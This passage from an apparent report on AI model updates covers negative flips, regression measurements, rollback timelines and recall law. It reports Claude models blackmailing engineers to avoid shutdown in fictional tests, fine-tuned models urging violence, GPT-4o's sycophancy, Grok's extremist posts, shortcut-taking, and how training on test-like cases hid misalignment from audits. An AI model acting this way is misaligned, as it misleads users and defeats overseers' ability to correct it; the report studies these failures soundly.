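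Suppose the old model answers 800 of a test's 1,000 items correctly and the new one answers 850. If there are 40 negative flips, the new model still gets 760 of those 800 right, so its other 90 correct answers are on items the old model got wrong. The negative flip rate is 40/1,000, or 4 percent, by the first definition and 40/800, or 5 percent, by the second. In the terms used earlier for software defects, the update fixed 90 errors and added 40, and rolling it back would reverse both changes.

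The same two scores can result from very different numbers of flips. A rise from 800 to 850 could come from no flips and 50 gains, or from as many as 150 flips and 200 gains.

Chance in training causes some flips. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data but started from different random weights. Both were 78.3 percent accurate, yet they differed on 10.4 percent of the images. If those differences were split evenly, replacing one model with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2 percent of images without improving accuracy.

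### Early results and ways to reduce flips

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study of negative flips in language models, reported them on more than 60 percent of items in some updates. It covers models that are now old, such as Llama 1 and 2, which the team fine-tuned separately for each task.

That figure appears to come from summarization, where they counted any drop in a summary's word overlap with a reference text as a flip. By this measure, about half of all items would flip even if the update changed the wording at random. On tasks with right and wrong answers, they list flip rates of about 2 to 12 percent of all items.

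They also found more flips when the overall gain was small. On a test of everyday reasoning, the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2 barely changed accuracy (from 72.7 to 72.9 percent) but caused flips on 10.3 percent of items. Microsoft's small Phi model improved from 32 to 70 percent between versions 1 and 1.5, with flips on 2.5 percent of items. Phi 1 had fewer right answers to lose, however, and the gap is smaller when flips are counted as a share of the old model's right answers (14 percent for Llama and 8 percent for Phi). On grade-school math, Phi 1 got 3.4 percent of items right, and Phi 1.5 got 59 percent of those wrong even though its overall score rose to 30 percent.

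To reduce flips, Echterhoff and colleagues trained a "compatibility adapter". They started with the new model's adapter for the task and trained it further. When the adapter predicted the next fragment correctly, training pulled its probabilities toward the new model's, and otherwise toward those of the old model, which might still have the right answer.

This method cut flips between Llama 1 and Llama 2 by about 40 percent on the everyday-reasoning test. Accuracy also rose by 6.6 points, which would reduce flips by itself. But total errors fell by only 24 percent, so the method seems to protect old answers in particular. It reduced flips much less for the Phi updates with large gains, and in one case slightly increased them.

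The adapter is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. Yan and colleagues had earlier used a version that gives more weight to examples the old model got right. In one experiment, it reduced flips from 6.4 to 2.4 percent of images at almost the same accuracy. Averaging the outputs of several models reduced flips to 1.7 percent but needed about 16 times as many weights.

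Other researchers set each weight to a value between its old and new ones, as *RAGFlip* (2026) describes. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes training that caps the flip rate at zero or a small constant. It also describes systems that keep both the old and new models and choose between their answers.

All these methods involve a trade-off, since the only sure way to avoid every flip is to keep the old model. They also protect only the behaviour that the developer tests or trains on. Answers can get worse even if the weights stay the same. *RAGFlip* measures flips that occur when a developer replaces the search tool that finds documents for a model.

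### Five updates to small open models

Sheng and Lu measured flips in five updates to open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights, released between late 2023 and spring 2025. They used two multiple-choice tests (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two math tests (GSM8K and MATH) and two programming tests (HumanEval and MBPP). They analyzed a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new model was so much stronger. The table gives the percentage of the old model's right answers that the new model got wrong.

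| Test | Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Qwen 2 to 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3 | 29.1 | 28.3 | 27.4 | 24.7 |
| GPQA | 41.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| GSM8K | 2.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| MATH | 5.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 | 6.1 | 17.7 |
| HumanEval | 12.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 10.4 | 25.4 |
| MBPP | 13.5 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 11.7 | 12.9 |

Accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 cases. The updated Mistral model failed more than half of the MATH problems that the old model had answered correctly, yet its MATH score rose by 1.8 points.

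The models probably lost less ability than the multiple-choice rates suggest. On GPQA, the old models got 28 to 33 percent right, and guessing among the four options would give 25 percent, so many of the correct answers that were lost were probably lucky guesses. The models also had to answer the multiple-choice questions without working through them first. The lowest rates are on GSM8K, where the stronger models already answered most items correctly.

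Sheng and Lu mainly wanted to know whether a developer could predict which answers would get worse. They tested two kinds of signal. One measures something about a single model, such as its confidence in its answer. The other measures a difference between the two versions, such as the change in the probability they give the same text. They checked whether each signal improved predictions that already used the new model's confidence.

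The best signal varied by task. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and was usually enough on GSM8K. Comparing the probabilities each version assigned to the text helped more often on MATH and code, though not for every update. That makes sense, because a program can look fluent and still fail on one line. Low confidence from the old model pointed to likely flips on MMLU-Pro, but for most updates it was little better than chance on HumanEval, so the flips were not simply the questions on which the old model had been unsure.

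Flips are also harder to predict in real use, when nobody knows which of the old model's answers were right. Sheng and Lu measured the chance that a signal ranks a random flip above a random item that did not flip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence on MMLU-Pro scored 0.82 to 0.85 among items the old model got right, but only 0.59 to 0.63 among all items. Low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong.

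They then tried a partial rollback, sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model. In three trials, this recovered 27 to 31 percent of the flips when they used signals that compare the two versions. Overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one trial, but stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third, because the old model also gave wrong answers where the new one would have been right. The trial that improved accuracy used a programming test with only 164 problems, and they chose the signals after seeing the results, so the method is still far from a dependable safeguard.

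### Regressions in current commercial models

The most careful measurement for recent commercial models is Xu and Wu's *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026). In July and August 2026, they ran 900 test items 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted an item as improved or worsened only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. When they shuffled the version labels to check for false positives, this method almost never found a change.

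| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items improved (%) | Items worsened (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad math | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad math | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
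| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

In total, the first upgrade improved 92 items and worsened 56. The second improved 67 and worsened 77, so on this sample it added more faults than it removed. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still gave inconsistent answers, so the sample is not typical of everyday use. The rates of improvement and worsening would be much lower on easy questions that every version gets right.

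Even a low chance that an update makes any one task worse can matter to a business that relies on a model for many tasks. If each of 20 tasks has an independent 5 percent chance of getting worse, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent.

Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's drop in instruction-following came from formatting. Its score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small formatting differences. A person reading the answer might not notice the change, but a program that expects an exact format could fail, much as one control unit in a car can fail when an update changes another.

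Single runs are a poor way to find such changes. Xu and Wu picked one run per version at random and found 175 switches from right to wrong across all their comparisons, including the direct move from GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol. Only 87 of these were real regressions by their 50-run standard, and the single runs missed another 115. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found a similar problem with Llama 3 and 3.1, where single runs missed 42 percent of the real changes and a quarter of the changes they did show were noise. Sheng and Lu's flip rates also rest on one answer per version, so some of their flips may reflect small shifts on questions the model already got right only about half the time.

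The prompt also matters. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query and compared the grades with human ones. With one fixed prompt, switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini caused regressions on 28.0 percent of items, while switching from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash caused them on 2.3 percent.

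The 28 percent must be a share of all items, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the old model's correct grades. Accuracy started between 56 and 60 percent and fell by about 21 points, whereas losing 28 percent of the correct grades would have lowered it by 17 points at most. The new model therefore misgraded roughly half of the items that the old model had graded correctly. With a second, more structured prompt, the same upgrade slightly improved accuracy, so its effect depended on instructions that users had written for the old model.

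Upgrades also have mixed results on longer tasks. On the 36 research and engineering tasks in *AutoLab* (2026), three of four upgrades brought modest gains, but Qwen 3.6 Plus did worse than Qwen 3.5 Plus.

### When training on one task changes conduct elsewhere

An update can worsen a model's conduct as well as its accuracy. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, made the model more flattering. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) measures how often models reach answers to science problems by a shortcut instead of a valid method. Each newer GPT and Gemini version in the comparison took fewer shortcuts than the one before. Claude Opus also improved up to version 4.7, but version 4.8 took more shortcuts and scored lower than 4.7.

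In a 2025 experiment with harmful training data, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that some answers suggested violence as a way to make money or argued for eradicating humanity.

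How often it happens depends on the questions and the model. Betley and colleagues' main rate of 20 percent came from eight questions they picked afterwards to show interesting behavior. The rate was 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights.

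Fine-tuning alone does not seem to be the cause. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and, for all but one dataset, trained a second copy on the same prompts with good answers. The copies trained on good answers showed almost no increase in misconduct. The harmful datasets also had different effects. Models with similar overall rates of misconduct could differ in whether they had become more deceptive, abusive or dangerous, so one overall score can hide a regression in conduct just as it can in accuracy.

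Researchers have not agreed on why the effect spreads so far. Some think training strengthens a harmful persona already present in the model. Others think the cause is the intent that the examples imply, or the training process.

Providers have no reason to train a model on insecure code for its own sake, so these experiments don't measure how often ordinary updates go wrong. However, a provider could cause the same effect by accident. Domingues and colleagues cite cases in which it followed training on harmless tasks that models had learned to cheat on.

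Stopping fine-tuning earlier often prevents a rise in misconduct. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and tested them. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant rise in misconduct until later. In five of the seven runs where misconduct rose, they could avoid the rise by stopping earlier and still keep at least 90 percent of the task performance.

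A lower measured rate may not mean the problem is gone, though. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work on three remedies that reduced misconduct, but certain prompts, including harmless ones, still triggered some of it. A test without those prompts would miss it.

### When a fix works only on its own test

Anthropic ran into a related problem when it tried to stop its Claude 4 models from blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down, which they sometimes did in fictional scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios. This reduced the average rate of misconduct on three such tests from 22 percent to only 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and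 a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 percent.

But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Once a developer has trained on a test, a good result on it is no longer strong evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way.

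Broader training carried over better. The team wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. Training on about 3 million tokens (fragments of text) of these conversations improved the test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did better on the audit. The quality of the advice also mattered. When the team skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misconduct rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

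In another experiment, training on documents about those principles and on stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. These are Anthropic's own results, on older models and mostly in invented scenarios. They still suggest that developers can benefit when training changes behaviour beyond its examples, provided they check the result on cases unlike those examples.

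## AI model updates that went wrong, and how long they took to reverse

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model for most users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI began a rollback on April 28 and then published a detailed account of how the update had passed its checks. Anthropic and xAI have also explained some of their own failures, so we can work out roughly how long each fault lasted and what delayed its removal.

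### GPT-4o: an update that trial users liked

OpenAI updated GPT‑4o to make its default personality "more intuitive and effective", according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data.

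OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model. It trains the model on examples of good responses, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. One signal might rate accuracy and another safety, and the developers decide how much weight to give each.

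The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a useful signal can change which answer training favors. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The frank answer wins on the main signal alone, but the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8 if user feedback gets 40 percent of the weight.

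In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but that any of them might have contributed to the problem. The resulting model praised people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, checked its safety and had experts try it by hand. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Results on the test questions were generally good, and the trial users seemed to like the update. But OpenAI's measures in such trials include the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on those ratings whether or not its advice had improved, and a larger trial would have had the same weakness.

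Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style. Nobody flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI went ahead because trial users liked the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) says OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers. In hindsight, that criticism is clearly right. However, OpenAI didn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to judge how reliable their warning was.

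OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone on Friday. Over the weekend, the company watched user feedback and its own data while people on social media mocked the chatbot's praise. By Sunday it knew something was wrong. CTV News' *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour* reports that chief executive Sam Altman publicly called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" that day.

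Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce ChatGPT's flattery. It began the full rollback on Monday and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. On Tuesday, Altman announced that free users had the old version back but paying users did not yet, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). The rollback was complete by May 2.

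OpenAI then promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B test results look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected few people to notice the difference.

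### When taking a model away caused the complaints

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and simultaneously retired GPT-4o and several older models from ChatGPT. The retirement came as a big surprise to Willison (2025), who wrote *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* cites a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had felt warm and understanding.

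By Sunday, August 10, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back. At first, subscribers could reach it only through a setting for older models. On August 12, OpenAI returned it to the normal menu for all paying users, and Altman pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) gives the same date for the announcement, five days after the removal.

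According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman called the sudden removal of the old models a mistake because people had built them into their work. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) attributes the backlash to the new model's colder manner. These are different complaints. A business whose prompts suddenly give different results has suffered a regression in the ordinary sense. Someone who misses an agreeable companion may also be worse off, but OpenAI had concluded in April that users liking a model is poor evidence that it is good for them. The Reddit upvotes don't show how many people had either problem.

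GPT-4o left ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, six months after its return. OpenAI had announced the date in advance, and the version for developers didn't change then. Notice may reduce objections, but it doesn't eliminate them. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, fans complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

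### Grok: old instructions in a new update

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI changed some code that prepares Grok's instructions, for reasons that are unclear. The change accidentally brought back discarded instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, be engaging and not worry about offending people.

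After an update in July 2025, Grok began echoing extremist posts. It praised Hitler and wrote antisemitic replies, some unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI noticed the problem on the morning of July 8 and disabled the chatbot 16 hours after the update's release. Its engineers tested Grok's instructions to find which lines were responsible, then removed the old code and reorganized the system. Grok was replying again by about July 12.

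The underlying language model had not changed, as xAI stressed in the statement copied by *Groks instructies*. xAI wrote that it follows standard procedures before releasing changes to Grok, but those procedures evidently did not catch the problem with this one. Checking only the model would not have revealed the fault, which was in the text that the surrounding software gave the model.

### Claude in 2025: three overlapping faults

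In August 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made its Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why the faults took weeks to resolve.

From August 5, some ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long prompts. At first this affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On August 29 Anthropic made a routine change to how it spreads requests across servers, and the share rose to 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misdirected message. After one message was misdirected, the user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

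On August 25, a misconfigured speed improvement began giving high probabilities to text fragments that made no sense in context. English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious errors. The problem lasted until August 28 in two Opus models and until September 2 in Sonnet 4. In Opus 4.1 it lasted 56.5 hours, according to a status notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*.

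The remaining fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next fragment of text and installed a workaround. On August 26, 2025, it replaced the workaround with what it believed was a proper fix. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for the chips. With the workaround gone, a shortcut for finding the most probable fragments could return completely wrong results.

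Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints and didn't investigate until late in the month. It had rolled out its changes to small groups of users first and run standard tests. The tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The misrouting was also hard to see at first because it affected few requests. Even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer, overall accuracy would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points. Privacy rules added to the delay by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

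Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4. The fix took until September 16 to reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud service, and was still rolling out on Amazon's when Anthropic published its account. The company rolled back the compiler-related change for one model on September 4, for another on September 12, and then for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records the incident as resolved on September 17. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests that run continuously on its live systems, and better tools for tracing complaints.

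### Claude Code in 2026: each change looked reasonable

Claude Code's users complained of another decline in quality in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes to the product around the model.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses could make the program look frozen. In its tests, medium had given slightly worse results with much less waiting. Users soon reported that the program seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company restored it to high on April 7. The software had worked as designed, but Anthropic had misjudged what users would accept in exchange for speed.

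On March 26 Anthropic released a change to delete old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. The program should have done this once, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. Claude kept working without its record of why it had made earlier choices. Human and AI reviewers, several kinds of automated tests and Anthropic's own staff using the program all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers took over a week to confirm the cause. They fixed it on April 10. When Anthropic later had Claude models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

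On April 16 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make Claude less wordy. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression, but broader tests run during an investigation showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

At least one of these faults was present on 41 of the 47 days between March 4 and April 20. To users, this could look like one long decline, even though the cause kept changing. Fortune (2026) reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions and others felt Anthropic had dismissed their complaints. Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples from users made the repairs possible.

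Anthropic's tests had again failed to reproduce the problems at first, seven months after the company promised to improve its testing. It now planned to have more staff use the public version and to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It would also use a more gradual rollout for any change that might make the model less capable.

### Faults that survive into the next model

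A rollback may remove a bad instruction completely, but a habit learned in training can spread to later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent. OpenAI measured the increase in November 2025 but didn't find it especially alarming.

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for a cause. It found that a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality favored metaphors about these creatures. Responses with that personality made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, so on average they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. Training had also spread the habit to responses without that personality, and later models could then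 learn it from text written by earlier ones.

OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026 and removed the reward signal and the affected training data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5, which also tended to mention goblins, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its Codex programming tool to avoid them. Returning to an older model to remove a few strange metaphors would have meant giving up GPT-5.5's improvements.

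Instructions can cause a similar problem when a correction goes too far. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI was fixing ChatGPT's reluctance to use people's names. The company admitted that it had overcorrected when it told an earlier model to use names less often. Little harm came of it, but as in a repeat recall, the company had to correct its own fix.

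### Finding the fault usually took longer than reversing it

The table gives dates for the incidents with the fullest accounts. "Recognized" means the company knew which change was at fault or had accepted that a release had gone wrong. Where a company gave no separate date for recognition, the table uses the repair date, which is the latest it could have been.

| Fault | Released | Recognized | First full reversal or fix | Full recovery | Days to reversal |
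|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, flattery | Apr. 24–25, 2025 | Apr. 27 | Apr. 28 | Apr. 29 to May 2 | 4 |
| Grok, extremist posts | July 7, 2025 | July 8 | July 8 | By about July 12 | Under 1 |
| ChatGPT, removal of GPT-4o | Aug. 7, 2025 | By Aug. 10 | Aug. 12 | Aug. 12, paying users | 5 |
| Claude, wrong servers | Aug. 5, 2025 | By Sept. 4 | Sept. 4 | After Sept. 16 | 30 |
| Claude, stray characters | Aug. 25, 2025 | By Sept. 2 | Sept. 2 | Sept. 2 | 8 |
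| Claude, compiler bug | Aug. 26, 2025 | By Sept. 4 | Sept. 4 | Sept. 12 or later | 9 |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | Mar. 4, 2026 | By Apr. 7 | Apr. 7 | Apr. 7 | 34 |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Mar. 26, 2026 | By Apr. 10 | Apr. 10 | Apr. 10 | 15 |
| Claude Code, word limit | Apr. 16, 2026 | By Apr. 20 | Apr. 20 | Apr. 20 | 4 |
| ChatGPT, goblins | By Nov. 2025 | Nov. 2025, cause later | Mar. 2026 | Not by GPT-5.5 | About 120 |

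Excluding the goblin incident, whose dates are approximate, the median time from release to reversal was 8 days. Detecting the problem generally took most of that time. OpenAI needed about three days to recognize GPT-4o's flattery and one day to roll most users back. Anthropic removed the word limit as soon as a test showed the damage. A provider that controls its servers can switch versions quickly, but it first has to trace scattered complaints to one of many recent changes.

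There are exceptions. Grok was offline for longer than xAI took to notice the fault, and Anthropic's routing fix took at least 12 days to roll out. Users complained early about Anthropic's lower default reasoning setting, but the company spent weeks trying to keep it. OpenAI also noticed the goblins early but thought they mattered little.

These delays matter more for hosted models than fast delivery might suggest, because releasing early usually avoids only more testing, while an early car update can save months of waiting for a workshop. Suppose two more weeks of testing would have caught any new faults, and each new fault does as much harm per day as the old one. If each new fault lasts 8 days, the break-even formula implies that releasing early does less harm than waiting when the update adds fewer than 14/8, or 1.75, new faults on average. If each lasts 34 days, the limit falls to about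 0.41.

### What the list of incidents leaves out

The table includes only faults that somebody noticed and the company admitted. Most of the accounts are from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google's absence doesn't show that its updates fail less often. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail. Some admissions also lack the dates needed to measure a delay. According to Wilkins in *Sam Altman Says Oops*, Altman conceded a little over three years after ChatGPT's launch that OpenAI had made a new version worse in some respect than the one before.

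Counting complaints instead would not solve the problem, because people also complain when little has changed. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated reports that Codex had become worse since a new model arrived in mid-September. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and repeatedly summarizing long conversations reduced accuracy. A bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. The team also noticed that people were using more complicated setups, which may explain part of the apparent decline.

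As with vehicle software, nobody publishes a full count of changes to deployed AI. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the April release was one of them, the company rolled back one in five, but one failure in five is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 72 percent. Each update also combined many smaller adjustments. The Codex team alone removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches for turning individual changes on or off, and was removing 80 more.

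The list also omits bad versions that never reached the public. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a model planned for October because of safety concerns (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Cancelling a release can prevent a fault from harming users, but there is then no rollback time to measure.

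## What recall practice suggests for changing and monitoring AI models

Recall law requires a manufacturer to describe a fault, offer a remedy and report how many units have received it. Providers of AI models could adopt much of this, but because models differ from cars and pumps, some of it would be easy to copy and some nearly impossible.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Delivering a fix is the easy part for a hosted model, because the provider controls the servers and can install an update or reverse a bad one centrally.

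The maker of an open-weight model can't contact everyone who has the weights or calculate a completion rate, because nobody keeps a register of who downloaded them. EU law already makes some allowance for this. New prohibitions in the EU's AI Act took effect on December 2, 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers should correct misuse that comes to light, as far as this is reasonable given how they released the system, for instance as open source. The duty to correct misuse is therefore probably weakest for open-weight models, which are also the hardest to fix after release.

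Defects in a model are also harder to define. The FDA tells device makers that they can't validate software without written requirements, including all its inputs and outputs and what counts as an error. A pump that accepts a five-digit flow rate has 100,000 possible entries, and a tester could try every one, including the leading zeros that froze the Ivenix pump. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments has 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 fragments. Its faults are also mostly tendencies. GPT-4o flattered people too often in April 2025, but there is no agreed limit on how often a model can praise people before it counts as a defect.

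Engineers can often show that they have removed a fault from ordinary code, but they can seldom do so for learned behavior, such as that of Waymo's cars. The difference is partly one of degree, since the FDA warns that testing can't find every hidden defect in ordinary software either. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is under control. The company acknowledges that these are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

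Most model updates also leave no record with a regulator, whereas a carmaker has to file a report even about a rearview camera that sometimes goes blank. The closest equivalent for AI is California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report the most serious incidents to the state. These incidents involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk, so developers would probably not have to report most of the ChatGPT and Claude faults of 2025 and 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the law a critical first step but argues that California still has to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

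### Frequent updates or fixed versions

When OpenAI explained the GPT-4o failure, it wrote that its tests won't catch everything and that real use helps it notice subtle problems, such as a change in tone. If that is right, a frozen model keeps every fault its tests missed. A central update can remove such a fault for everyone within a day or two of the provider recognizing it, including people who would never choose a new version themselves.

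Threats also change, and a model that is never updated stays vulnerable to published prompts that get around its safeguards. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers made a similar argument to Congress about security files. The EU's new prohibitions also support updating, because a provider that never changed its product could not correct the misuse people report.

Medical device regulators start from the opposite position. The FDA treats evidence that software works as applying to the version the maker tested, so any change puts that evidence in doubt. Ren and colleagues argue that if less rigorous approval does lead to more problems, hospitals should not adopt new AI-enabled devices widely until there is robust evidence for them. They would prefer a controlled introduction with closer monitoring. A company that has tested a model on its own invoices also has reason to want a fixed version, since its results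 apply only to the model it tested.

Fixed versions can also keep an error from affecting every user at once. In 2003 Dan Geer and other security researchers warned that one operating system's dominance exposed most of the world's computers to the same attack. Suppose each version of a model has a 5 percent chance of a serious fault. If all hospitals run the same version, the chance that they all fail together is 5 percent. If half run a different version, and the faults are independent, that chance falls to 0.25 percent, but the chance that at least some hospitals fail rises to almost 10 percent. The average number of failures stays the same, so variety helps only when simultaneous failures do extra harm.

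Pinning (staying on a chosen version) is a weak way to get that variety. If every customer pins the same version, they all share its errors. Two versions from one provider probably also share many faults, because they often share training data. A hospital worried about simultaneous failure would therefore do better to use models from different providers.

Both sides have made some concessions. The FDA now lets device makers get certain changes approved in advance, which partly answers the complaint that validation is too slow. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised advance notice if the company removes GPT-4o again, and CrowdStrike lets customers delay installing its update files.

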